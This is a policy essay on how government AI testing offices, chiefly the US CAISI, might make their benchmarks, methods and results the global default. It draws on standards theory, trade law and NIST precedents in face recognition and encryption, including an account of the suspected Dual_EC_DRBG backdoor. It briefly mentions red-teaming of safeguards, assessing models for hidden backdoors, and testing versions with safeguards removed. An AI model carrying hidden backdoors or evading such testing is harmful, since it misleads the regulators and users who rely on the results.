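# Government AI Evaluation and Trusted Benchmarks as a Path to Global Default Standards

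## What does it mean for a government benchmark to become a global default?

Since 2023, a number of governments have set up offices to test advanced AI models, mainly the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. Staff give a model questions or tasks, score its output, and publish some of their findings, along with guidance for others who want to run such tests. None of this binds anyone abroad. But a bank in São Paulo or a ministry in Nairobi that wants to know how well a model can break into computer networks needs a test, and few organisations employ the specialists needed to write a good one, so it is easier to borrow one. If enough companies and governments borrow from the same source, its way of measuring becomes the global default, meaning the one people use unless they have a reason to use another.

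The US government openly says it wants to be that source. Whether other countries should accept this depends a good deal on exactly what they would be adopting.

### Benchmarks, evaluations and standards

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models. The simplest kind has several hundred multiple-choice questions and an answer key, and a model's score is the share of questions it answers correctly. Others have open-ended tasks, and a grader (often a second language model) marks the responses against a list of criteria.

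An evaluation is any organised test of a model or system, and running a benchmark is only one kind. In red-teaming, testers attack a model's safeguards to see what gets through. In an uplift study, researchers compare people who have a model's help with people who have, say, only an internet search. Benchmarks suit some of this work and not the rest. Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, reports the view of NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that they work best where tasks are structured, verifiable and stable over time, and less well where judgement is subjective or a human takes part. NIST is a measurement agency and regulates nobody. It has been putting out guidance for one kind of evaluation after another, most recently with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft open for comment until February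 2027. ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI, of which more below.)

The field's basic terms are still loosely defined. When NIST released *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft method for building customised assessments, it asked the public how to define testing, evaluation, validation and verification. In another draft, on AI measurement generally, NIST staff wrote that they do not believe anyone can develop a single meaningful metric for all of AI. So a global default, if one comes, will be a collection of practices and tests for particular purposes, and one country could easily lead on cyber tests while another leads on something else.

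A technical standard is a documented, agreed way of doing or measuring something. It is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Formal standards are those adopted by a recognised standards body. For AI, the main international bodies are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), where national delegations negotiate the texts. Other standards are *de facto*, meaning they are standards because people use them. A national document can become a standard without an international vote, as NIST's catalogue of security and privacy controls, SP 800-53, shows. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, US procurement rules now require federal contractors to implement it.

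The United States is pursuing both the formal and the informal route. In February 2026, NIST launched a programme on AI agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars. The first is US leadership in international standards bodies, and the second is open-source protocols, which spread when programmers adopt them.

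A default is whatever people widely use, whether or not it is a formal standard. A formal standard that nobody follows is therefore not a default, but a free piece of software can become one before any standards committee has considered it.

### Method, test and result

Three different things can become a default: the method, the test and the result.

A method is a way of testing, including how to choose tasks, prompt the model, and report the scores. The best AI example so far is *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (NIST AI 800-2), a draft that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published in January 2026. The draft describes its practices as preliminary and voluntary, and is written for technical staff at AI developers, companies that deploy AI, and outside evaluators. It covers defining an objective, choosing benchmarks, running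 the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

By July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of evaluation bodies from nine countries and the European Union, had issued its own guide for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide builds on existing guidance and names NIST's draft as the most notable part of it. It follows NIST on three design principles: scores should be comparable between models, test conditions should resemble real use, and costs should stay under control. But the Network replaces NIST's term "performance optimisation" with "capability elicitation", meaning an evaluator's effort to bring out a model's full ability through prompts, tools and computing budget, and gives more specific advice on how to do it. The guide is a mild case of adoption, since the United States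 belongs to the Network.

A test consists of the tasks, the answer key and the software that runs them. Inspect, a free program from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and Moonshot, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, are good examples. According to the Network, both come with a significant number of public benchmarks already installed. People who download Inspect don't have to agree with the British government. They get ready-made tasks and scoring code, and they will probably use these unless they look for alternatives. Universities and companies wrote most of these benchmarks, though, so a government can supply the default software without having written the questions.

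A result is a finding about a particular model. In the summer of 2026, CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the home page of the renamed centre, features the assessment. A regulator in a third country could use that assessment to decide whether to let public offices use the model, without doing any testing of its own. If regulators did this routinely, CAISI's results would be a default.

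Accepting a result takes much more trust than accepting a method or a test. Anyone can read a method, argue with it and drop the bad parts. Anyone with the files and a computing budget can rerun a public test, read the questions and check the scores. Accepting a result means believing that the evaluator picked fair tasks, tried equally hard to get the best performance from each model, made no serious coding mistakes and did not leave out inconvenient findings. Little of that is visible in a score. To produce one, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, evaluators experiment with the tools and software around a model to find the setup in which it performs best. They then read through hundreds of pages of output to learn, among other things, whether the model failed a question because the question was flawed.

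A sceptical laboratory can repeat CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai released it as an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Outside laboratories cannot check much of CAISI's other testing this way. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, and that developers frequently provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

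A government can also classify the benchmarking process itself. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) instructs several departments to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross the threshold for special handling, and the government shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Participation by developers is voluntary, and the order states that it should not be read as a licensing scheme. A foreign government could receive only the results and could not examine the method or the tasks.

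### The government evaluators

The bodies most likely to supply a default, or to resist someone else's, are these:

- **United States:** CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and concentrates on cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
- **United Kingdom:** UK AISI, which the government founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models (the most capable of their time) and maintains Inspect.
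- **European Union:** the AI Office, part of the European Commission, differs from the national institutes in that it also enforces law, namely the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.
- **Singapore:** the AI Safety Institute works from Nanyang Technological University, alongside the government-backed AI Verify Foundation.
- **Japan:** the AI Safety Institute, inside the government's Information-technology Promotion Agency, writes guidance on evaluation and red-teaming.
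- **South Korea:** the AI Safety Institute belongs to a state research institute for electronics and telecommunications.
- **Canada:** the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which awkwardly shares the initials CAISI with the American centre, funds and carries out research on AI risks.
- **Australia:** the AI Safety Institute, the newest of the group, sits in the federal industry department.
- **France:** INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, coordinates existing state laboratories and agencies.

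All of these governments belong to the Network, as does Kenya's. The Network began in November 2024 and was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025.

### CAISI: one office, three names

CAISI began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, announced that he would turn it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In his statement, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Renamed to Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, he complained that officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would no longer be limited in that way. The new name dropped the word "safety", but much of the work continued. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post for the advocacy group Americans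 for Responsible Innovation, quoted a reaction welcoming the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name.

The mandate gives the centre several jobs with competing aims. It is to be industry's main government contact for testing. It helps write guidelines and voluntary standards, signs agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of national security risks. It also assesses the systems of "adversaries", including for hidden backdoors, and tracks the United States' position in the international competition. It represents American interests abroad, where NIST says its task is to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology and "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards".

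A foreign reader will notice that the office measuring American and Chinese models is also charged with helping America win. That does not make its measurements wrong, but they will need support from something other than the office's own authority.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* gives the full text. The new term covers exactly the technologies that US law already defines as artificial intelligence, and agencies need not alter older documents. CAISI took its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Most of the documents that matter for its influence abroad predate the change and use the name CAISI.

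The new vocabulary is a small handicap for a country that hopes others will adopt its documents. Researchers already use "superintelligence" to mean a machine that surpasses humans at every cognitive task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* warns that the two meanings could be confused. A laboratory abroad that reads the November draft on "SI-driven uplift" has to know that the draft concerns ordinary AI models.

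### The American aim and the opposing wish

The policy behind the mandate is the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025. Its evaluation chapters recommend that NIST and CAISI advance the science of measuring AI, bring agencies and researchers together at least twice a year, test frontier models (including Chinese ones) for national security risks, and write guidance to help federal agencies evaluate AI systems for their own purposes. IFP notes that these recommendations do not legally bind the agencies.

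Outside groups had pressed for something like this. The ARC Prize Foundation sent the government its advice while the plan was being prepared. The foundation is a non-profit that produces a well-known series of reasoning benchmarks, so it has a stake in the outcome. *Benchmarks Matter* argued that international bodies are writing AI standards now, that the United States should drive those discussions rather than adapt to other countries' rules, and that benchmarks lay the foundation for the standards. The ARC Prize Foundation wanted a central benchmarking office in government, with outside organisations building many of the tests.

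The phrase "global default" comes from a 2026 paper on CAISI's resources by the think tank IFP. The paper sorts the centre's duties into four groups, the last of which is to distribute findings, shape international standards and work with industry so that American companies succeed and "American standards become the global default". It is mostly about funding (CAISI has about $15 million a year, and IFP thinks the full job needs at least $84 million), and IFP's plan for making American standards the default relies largely on larger American teams in standards bodies. *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, a government website, says more bluntly that whoever builds the largest ecosystem "will set the global standards". This predicts that whoever has the most market share will also decide how AI is measured, which may or may not hold for tests, because a buyer can get them from someone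 other than the seller of the model.

The opposing view is that no single country should set the tests. In the cooperative version of this view, governments develop common tests together. The Network says its purpose is to build "internationally recognised approaches" to measuring advanced AI, wording that puts no member's approach first. In the more self-reliant version, called evaluation sovereignty, a state should itself be able to test the models it depends on.

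How much the two sides disagree depends on whether methods, tests or results are at stake. They hardly disagree over methods. The Network changed some of the terms in an American draft and issued it as joint guidance, which both sides can count as a success. Tests are harder because whoever maintains the software and selects the tasks has continuing influence over what everyone else measures, although other countries can copy and change open code. Results leave little room for compromise. A government that accepts CAISI's finding on a model in place of its own has let an American office decide a question of fact for it, and has no way to challenge that finding if the evidence is secret.

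## How does one country's way of measuring come to be used by others?

Economists call the choice of a common standard a coordination problem, meaning that each party does best when it does what the others do. For example, *Standards for global markets* (Büthe and Mattli, 2010) describes a fire that destroyed much of historic Baltimore early in the twentieth century. Crews came from as far away as New York, but most could only watch because their hoses did not fit the city's hydrants. Almost any common fitting would have worked, but whichever one the cities picked, some of them would have had to pay for new hydrants, and each had reason to hope that the others would pay.

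AI tests raise the same difficulty. A buyer who has an American score for one model and a European score for another can't easily tell which model is better. Both governments therefore gain if they agree on one test, but each would prefer to use its own.

In *Global Communications and National Power* (1991), Krasner found this kind of dispute in broadcasting, radio spectrum and telecommunications. Governments could see several agreements that would leave everyone better off, but they disagreed over which to make. Krasner described this as a disagreement about which point to choose on the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. He explained the results by the interests and relative power of the states involved.

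### A worked example

Suppose country A has written test A and country B has written test B, and each country must choose one of the two to use. The table shows each country's benefit, with country A's first.

| | Country B uses test A | Country B uses test B |
|---|---|---|
| **Country A uses test A** | 4, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **Country A uses test B** | 0, 0 | 3, 4 |

If two countries use the same test, each gets 3 points because their results are comparable. The country that wrote the test gets 1 more because its laboratories already know how to run it. If each country uses its own test, each gets 1 point. If each uses the other's, both get 0, because their results aren't comparable and neither country is familiar with the test it is using.

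The two outcomes in which both countries use the same test are stable, because neither country gains by switching alone. If both use test A and country B returns to its own test, country B's benefit falls from 3 to 1. If country A switches instead, its benefit falls from 4 to 0. The same reasoning holds in reverse when both use test B. The outcome in which each country uses its own test is unstable, because either could raise its benefit from 1 to 3 by adopting the other's. These payoffs don't determine which test will win, but they do give an advantage to the country that goes first. If country A commits to test A and country B believes the commitment, country B does best by following, and country A gets 4.

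Distrust lowers a country's benefit from using the foreign test by some amount, d. For example, country B may suspect that test A favors country A's models. If both countries use test A, country B gets 3 − d, but it would get 1 by switching to its own test, so it keeps using test A only if d is at most 2. If d is greater than 2, each country does better with its own test whatever the other does, so they won't use the same test even if one chooses first.

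Some of these breakdowns are wasteful. With a d of 3, if both countries use test A, country A gets 4 and country B gets nothing, but their total is still higher than the 2 they would get from separate tests. Country A could transfer something worth 2 points to country B, and both would be better off than with separate tests. Some transfer can achieve this for any d below 5. In practice, country A could offer computing time, training, or a share in writing the tasks. A share in writing the tasks is probably best, because it would also reduce the distrust.

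For the same two countries, d can vary with what they might share. It can be close to zero for a published method and easily more than 2 for a finding from secret tests.

### Early users and lock-in

With more than two countries, it matters how many already use a test. Benchmarks have a network effect, meaning that they become more useful to each user as others adopt them. A new model's score means more when evaluators have already run a hundred other models on the same tasks. Suppose each existing user is worth one point to a newcomer, and seven countries use test A while two use test B. The newcomer will choose A, even if it trusts B more, unless its distrust of A exceeds its distrust of B by more than five points.

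Switching costs then keep users where they are. Büthe and Mattli give the example of electrical plugs, where a common design would require hundreds of millions of adapters and eventually new sockets in many countries. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) argue in *Coordination and Lock-In* that switching costs and network effects can lock whole markets into early choices. Firms therefore compete hardest at the start, using introductory offers and price wars to win customers from whom they hope to profit later. A firm also has an advantage if buyers merely expect it to win. This may be one reason for a government to announce early that its standards will be the global ones.

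AI tests probably lock users in less than electrical plugs do. A laboratory can run two benchmarks on the same model with some extra computing, and evaluators have to replace a benchmark anyway once every new model gets nearly full marks. The software that runs the tests is harder to replace because staff will have written their own tasks for it. Changing how results are reported makes it hard to compare new results with old ones. So a country that moves first has a better chance of keeping its lead in software and methods than in any particular set of questions.

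### Whose standard wins?

The two countries in the example are equally strong. Real ones are not, and scholars disagree about which kind of strength matters.

In a 2007 summary of his book *All Politics Is Global* for Cato Unbound, political scientist Daniel Drezner argues that governments that regulate large markets set the rules that others follow. At the time, these were the United States and the European Union. The rest of the world goes along when the two agree. If they disagree, each promotes its own rules and other countries divide between them, as happened with genetically modified crops. Whether they agree depends on adjustment costs, the costs to domestic groups of giving up existing rules. These are highest in mature industries that cannot move, such as farming.

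Smaller countries can block a proposal in a body where everyone has a vote, but the great powers then move the issue to another body. Drezner's example is internet governance, where the Americans and Europeans bypassed the International Telecommunication Union and created a new organisation to manage domain names. Bach's review of Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) describes another possible result of disagreement, the "sham standard", a text that everyone can sign but that is too vague to enforce. Bach also notes that Drezner's theory rests on few cases, and that agreement should get harder as China and India join the great powers.

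Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, thinks one great power's rules can prevail without another's consent. Bradford (2014) calls this the Brussels effect in *Exporting Standards* and gives five conditions for it. The jurisdiction must have a large market, the capacity to write and enforce rules, and a preference for strict ones. It must regulate something that can't move elsewhere, such as consumers, rather than something that can, such as investors. Finally, companies must find it better to follow one rule everywhere than to make different versions for different markets. When all five conditions hold, companies choose to follow the strictest rule everywhere. Some then lobby their own governments to adopt it, so that domestic competitors face the same burden.

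Bradford explicitly disagrees with Drezner. She argues that when her conditions hold, the stricter regulator's standard prevails, so rival standards don't emerge even when two equal powers disagree. But these conditions are hard to meet. European rules on scrapping old cars had very little effect on American manufacturers, who sold almost no cars in Europe, while Korean and Japanese firms with a strong presence there did adjust.

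Büthe and Mattli examine how standards are set within ISO and IEC, the two bodies behind most international product standards. They argue that if market power decided the outcomes, American and European firms should do about equally well. To test this, they surveyed firms in five manufacturing industries in the United States and four European countries, and received 1,385 responses. About 93 per cent of the European firms thought standards should be developed first and foremost at the international level, compared with 52 per cent of the American firms. American firms were also more likely to report that the first draft of a new international standard differed from their existing practices.

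They attribute this to how the two sides organise themselves at home. A European country usually has a single national standards body, which passes on news from Geneva and settles a common position. The United States has hundreds of competing organisations, which treat such news as a benefit for paying members. By the public enquiry stage, the last point at which a firm can influence the technical content, 83 per cent of European firms typically knew about a new standard, against fewer than 70 per cent of American ones. When firms on either side succeeded, they named early involvement as the main reason. The Regulatory Review's *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (2011), Büthe and Mattli's summary of their book *The New Global Rulers*, reports that American interests tend to win in finance, where American institutions are better coordinated.

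The survey is from 2001 and 2002 and covers industries such as chemicals and steel, so it is weak evidence about AI. It also predates much of China's rise at ISO and IEC. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* describes a dramatic increase in Chinese participation and leadership at both over the past few decades.

CAISI's prospects look poor under Bradford's theory, because its tests are voluntary and nobody loses access to the American market by ignoring them. The EU, by contrast, can make testing a legal duty, and *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) assessed which parts of its AI Act, then still a proposal, might spread in this way. Drezner's theory is more favorable to the United States, which has a large market and is acting while few countries have invested much in their own way of testing. He would still expect it to need European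 agreement.

If Büthe and Mattli are right, the Institute for Progress's plan to send larger American teams to standards bodies will work only if the teams arrive early and agree among themselves. That may be difficult, because in NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), written under President Biden, the federal government is one participant among many in a system that the private sector leads. Büthe and Mattli blame a similar arrangement for American losses.

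The disagreement is partly about which route a standard takes. Büthe and Mattli have the best evidence on what committees adopt, and Bradford has the best evidence on what companies do to enter a market. None of the three says much about free software, which people can adopt without going through a committee or regulator.

### Standards bodies and trade law

ISO and IEC work through national member bodies. Experts in a working group draft a text, which goes through proposal, preparatory, committee, enquiry and approval stages and gets more specific at each. The drafters look for consensus, which the rules define as the absence of sustained opposition, and anyone who objects has to give technical reasons. The members then vote on the final text, with one vote per country, and adoption takes a supermajority. The committee does not reopen a question it has settled unless the members reject the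 whole draft, so a country that first proposes a better way to score benchmarks at the enquiry stage is probably too late to get it adopted.

International standards bodies mainly spread methods. ISO and IEC have already published several AI standards, and they could agree on how evaluators should choose tasks or report uncertainty. Standardising a test is harder, because few sets of questions would still be difficult for new models by the time the standard was published. A standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, according to *Role of Standards* (2024), part of a report by NTIA, a telecommunications agency in the US commerce department. NIST made a similar distinction in its 2024 plan, which listed testing methods and metrics as ready for standardisation, though some needed more study, and test datasets as needing more scientific work first.

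Cost also limits who uses the results. NTIA found that buying the standards cited in the comments it received would cost more than $1,700. The public could read one relevant draft only by going through a member body.

International standards are voluntary, but trade law gives governments a reason to use them. The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, in force since 1995, is meant to keep regulations, standards, and testing and certification procedures from creating unnecessary obstacles to trade, according to WTO's *Technical Barriers to Trade* (2014). Under Article 2.4, in WTO's *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, a government that needs a technical regulation must use the relevant international standard as a basis for it if one exists or is nearly complete, unless the standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective.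 If the regulation follows the standard and has such an objective, other members must presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle, although they can try to prove otherwise.

The agreement has no list of bodies whose standards count as international. In 2000, the WTO committee that oversees it adopted six principles for developing such standards:

- transparency
- openness
- impartiality and consensus
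- effectiveness and relevance
- coherence
- attention to the needs of developing countries

A benchmark that CAISI wrote alone would not meet the openness requirement, however good it was, and no country would have a duty to use it. If the United States persuaded an open international body to adopt the same benchmark, Article 2.4 could apply. Article 2.4 can therefore spread only what such a body has adopted, which for AI is currently methods.

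The agreement has other limits. It covers goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service, so it is unclear how far these rules extend to AI. A government could also justify its own cyber tests by citing national security, which the agreement treats as a legitimate objective. Even a clear case can take too long to resolve. In 1986 a Japanese association adopted a safety standard for skis that no foreign manufacturer met, arguing that Japanese snow was different. Büthe and Mattli report that the Japanese withdrew it after the American and European governments began a dispute under the trade rules of the day, but by then most of the season's skis had been sold.

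### Reference in law and public procurement

A legislature can make a voluntary standard binding by requiring it in a law. It can also leave the standard voluntary and reward its use. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a company that follows the official European standards meets the requirements those standards cover. Either way, officials don't have to write all the technical detail into the law. Countries also copy one another's laws, and one that copies a law in full may adopt the standards it refers to. Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, explains that European rules appeal to governments with small administrations because they are detailed, they exist in many languages, and the EU offers help with applying them.

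When a law refers to a standard, it usually spreads a method of measurement, and it can spread a specific test if it names one. Lawmakers still have to decide what score is good enough. NTIA points out that many standards provide a way to measure a risk but do not set the level at which it becomes unacceptable, so meeting such a standard does not prove that a system is safe. Two countries could use the same American test of how much a model helps with cyberattacks, and one could allow a model that the other bans.

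A government agency can require a standard through public procurement without a new law. It makes the standard a condition of its order, as US procurement rules do with NIST's catalogue of security controls. It can require suppliers to follow a certain method, run a certain benchmark, or hold a favourable result from a particular evaluator. The effect abroad depends on conditions much like Bradford's. A foreign developer has to want the contract, and has to find it easier to test one model once than to treat each customer separately. The second condition should often hold, because developers tend to sell the same model in many countries and can reuse the same test report.

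### Mutual recognition

Even countries that agree on a method may refuse each other's results. American and European regulators were among those who agreed on a "World Side Impact Dummy" for car crash tests in 2004. But when Büthe and Mattli wrote in 2010, the two sides still required different dummies, and manufacturers had to test everything at least twice. Under mutual recognition, each country accepts the other's results, so the results themselves spread. The OECD runs such a system for chemical safety data.

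For physical measurement, the main agreement is the 1999 Mutual Recognition Arrangement of the International Committee for Weights and Measures (CIPM). Its members are national metrology institutes, which maintain their countries' measurement standards (NIST is the American one). They recognise one another's calibration certificates, but only for measurements that the issuing institute has shown it can make. Institutes show this by measuring the same object, such as a reference weight, and publishing how far their values differ. Experts from other institutes review each institute's claims, and a public database lists what each can measure and with what uncertainty.

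Ordinary testing laboratories have a parallel system. An accreditation body inspects a laboratory, normally against the standard ISO/IEC 17025, and confirms that it is competent to carry out particular tests. Under an arrangement that the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) set up, accreditation bodies also inspect one another, and each treats the laboratories that the others have approved as equivalent to those it has approved itself. A regulator can then accept a foreign laboratory's report without visiting the laboratory, although the arrangement does not require it to.

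An AI version would need a counterpart to the reference weight. An open-weight model might work, since every institute could run an identical copy and compare scores. The institutes would also have to agree on a method and state a margin of error, or they couldn't tell a real disagreement from chance. Recognition reduces the distrust cost, d, without requiring faith in another government. Country B still runs its own tests, and accepts country A's results because the two have repeatedly measured the same thing and got the same answer. However, these comparisons can't reveal that the shared test measures the wrong thing, because all the institutes would still agree on the result.

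### Free software and data

A government can also give its tests away, which requires no vote or treaty. NIST's encryption standards benefited from being free for anyone to use. Free evaluation software spreads a test, but not the results of running it. It usually spreads a method too, because many users will keep the default settings for prompts, number of attempts and scoring.

This is the introductory offer Farrell and Klemperer describe, except that a government needn't raise the price later to recover its costs. Open code also limits distrust, since a suspicious ministry can delete a task it considers unfair or keep its own version. But if every country does this, their scores are no longer comparable and the network effect disappears, so whoever maintains the main version has to make changes that other users will accept.

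Widely used software can later become the basis of a formal standard. NIST argued in its 2024 plan that a standard has a better chance of adoption abroad when it draws on users' practical experience, which several years of running the same code would provide. NIST also wrote that users must see a standard as neutral between nations. That will be harder for CAISI while its mandate is to ensure American dominance of international standards.

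## What happened when governments set tests in other fields?

NIST has tested face recognition software for more than two decades, and buyers abroad have relied on the results although no treaty or committee required them to. This is the closest precedent for an American AI benchmark that others use by default. NIST's record in encryption is more mixed. Companies worldwide use a cipher that it picked in an open competition, but it also endorsed a random-number generator that probably contained an American backdoor. In car safety, other countries copied the American idea but wrote their own tests. For chemicals, governments made a binding agreement to accept one another's test results.

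### Face recognition

Face recognition software turns each photograph into a list of numbers, then compares two lists to get a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software reports a match. A false positive occurs when the software matches photographs of two different people, and a false negative occurs when it fails to match two photographs of the same person. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

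NIST began testing commercial face recognition software in 2002, according to NTIA. Developers send NIST a compiled program, which NIST can run without seeing the source code. In the 2018 round, according to Machine Design, NIST ran these programs on 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people and did not share the photographs with the developers. This made the photographs a sequestered test set, meaning test data that developers can't train on. Withholding them helps because a developer who has the test photographs can keep adjusting the software until it does well on those particular pictures, as Patrick Grother, who works on the tests at NIST, explained in Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018).

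NIST keeps the test photographs secret but makes its method public. Before the 2018 round, it posted a draft of the technical specification and the goals of the test online and asked for comments, Identity Week reported. Afterwards it published each developer's results by name. A company that does badly therefore knows what NIST measured, without having had to disclose its code.

Foreign companies can enter NIST's face recognition tests on the same terms as American ones. In 2017, NIST and IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a face recognition challenge with cash prizes. The winners were Yitu, a Chinese company, and NTechLab, a Russian one. Results like these can reassure foreign buyers who suspect NIST of favouring American products.

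India's police were one such buyer. In 2019 the National Crime Records Bureau invited bids for a face recognition system for some 16,000 police stations, giving preference to companies that had taken part in NIST's test. When bidders complained, an official replied that this would help different systems work together, Biometric Update reported. However, the test measures accuracy, not whether systems work together. The bureau also planned to use NIST's results to judge accuracy. Some companies objected because certain Indian firms had never entered the test, while another wanted only NIST's recent results to count, according to Biometric Update.

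So an American result influenced an Indian purchase with no agreement between the two governments. The requirements soon caused local resentment because they seemed to favour large foreign suppliers, and the bureau revised the tender in response. A later tender leaned towards Indian vendors, according to Biometric Update. Indian firms objected to the measurements' effect on their chances of winning, but nobody appears to have shown that NIST's measurements were wrong.

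#### The 2019 demographic study

NIST's best-known face recognition study tested whether the software works equally well for everyone. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US mugshots, applications for visas and immigration benefits, and border crossings.

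False positive rates often differed between demographic groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3. With good-quality photographs from immigration applications, false positives were most common for West African, East African and East Asian faces and least common for Eastern European ones. Several algorithms from China, however, had low false positive rates on East Asian faces. Women had more false positives than men, though this difference was smaller than the one between races.

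False positives were also higher for African American women in some searches of a whole database. This matters because a false match in such a search can lead to a false accusation, according to NIST's explanation, which Price (2019) reproduces in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*. But the algorithms that treated groups most equally were also among the most accurate, and Grother and colleagues could not detect any difference in false positives for a few very accurate ones.

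The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, used the same data to argue that the problem was small. It pointed out that only four of the 116 algorithms NIST tested on US mugshots had a false match rate above 1 per cent for any demographic group. Both claims can be true. If an algorithm wrongly matches 1 in 100,000 pairs of faces from one group and 1 in 1,000 from another, the second rate is a hundred times the first, but both are below 1 per cent. Whether those rates are acceptable depends on what the software is used for, such as unlocking a phone or identifying suspects.

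Both sides accepted NIST's numbers and argued only about what they meant, which is about as much trust as a measurement agency can get. The findings probably gained trust because they were awkward for the American government. HSToday's *CBP Defends Facial Recognition Use After NIST Report Finds Bias in Technology* describes how US Customs and Border Protection had to defend its use of the technology after they came out. Grother and colleagues also published more than 1,200 pages of charts with the results for every algorithm, and advised system owners to test their software on their own images rather than rely only on NIST's figures.

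Years of testing have since fed into formal standards. In 2023 NIST split the programme into one track for recognising identities and another for analysing images. AFCEA reported that results from the second track would inform ISO/IEC 29794-5, a standard on face image quality.

### Encryption

A cipher is a standard way of scrambling data rather than a test, but its history is relevant because NIST had to persuade foreigners to rely on one that an American agency might have tampered with.

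#### The AES competition

NIST needed a new cipher in the 1990s because the existing US standard, DES, had become too easy to crack. IBM designed DES in the 1970s with changes from the National Security Agency (NSA), which both protects American communications and intercepts foreign ones. The NSA did not explain its changes at the time, and people suspected a backdoor for years.

NIST held a public competition to choose the replacement, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). It called for entries in 1997 and accepted fifteen the following year, including designs from Belgium, Japan, South Korea and Costa Rica. Cryptographers then tried to break them. The entrants had a strong incentive to find flaws in one another's designs, and they published what they found. NIST narrowed the field to five and in 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, over finalists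 that included an entry from IBM. Rijndael became a US standard in 2001 and later an ISO/IEC standard.

AES is now the default cipher in most of the world, although China and Russia have national ciphers. Foreign users don't have to trust NIST to use AES, because NIST didn't design it, NIST published its reasons for choosing it, and researchers have been looking for weaknesses in it for more than 25 years. AES is also free and fast.

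#### Dual_EC_DRBG

NIST did none of this for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that the NSA designed. Encryption software needs random numbers to make secret keys, so anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys.

The generator holds a secret number, *s*, and uses two public points, *P* and *Q*, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object on which it is possible to multiply a point by a whole number. At each step it computes *sQ* and outputs most of the digits of one coordinate. It also computes *sP*, which gives the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever picked the points chose *P* to be a multiple of *Q*, so that *P* = *dQ*, and kept *d*. Then

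*sP* = *s*(*dQ*) = *d*(*sQ*).

The output reveals nearly all of *sQ*, and a computer can quickly try the possibilities for the missing digits. Multiplying *sQ* by *d* then gives *sP*, which reveals the next secret number and all later output. Predicting the output without *d* is infeasible, and nobody can practically calculate *d* from the two points. The design was public, but outsiders could not tell whether the NSA knew *d*.

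ISO adopted the generator in November 2005, before NIST did, according to Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. In 2007, mathematicians in private industry showed that it could hide a backdoor, but both bodies kept it. In September 2013, the press reported on documents from Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. According to iTnews' *NSA backs down in encryption row*, which carries a Reuters investigation, ISO's approval was described as a success in internal documents, and budget papers included a request for money to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption. Reuters had also reported that the US government paid the security company RSA $10 million to include the generator in a software kit for programmers.

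Nobody has publicly produced *d*, so the backdoor is strictly speaking still a suspicion, but the suspicion was enough to end official support for the generator. Kelsey (2015), a NIST cryptographer, reports that the agency advised the public that autumn to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and reopened for comment the standards that contained it. ISO also withdrew its endorsement.

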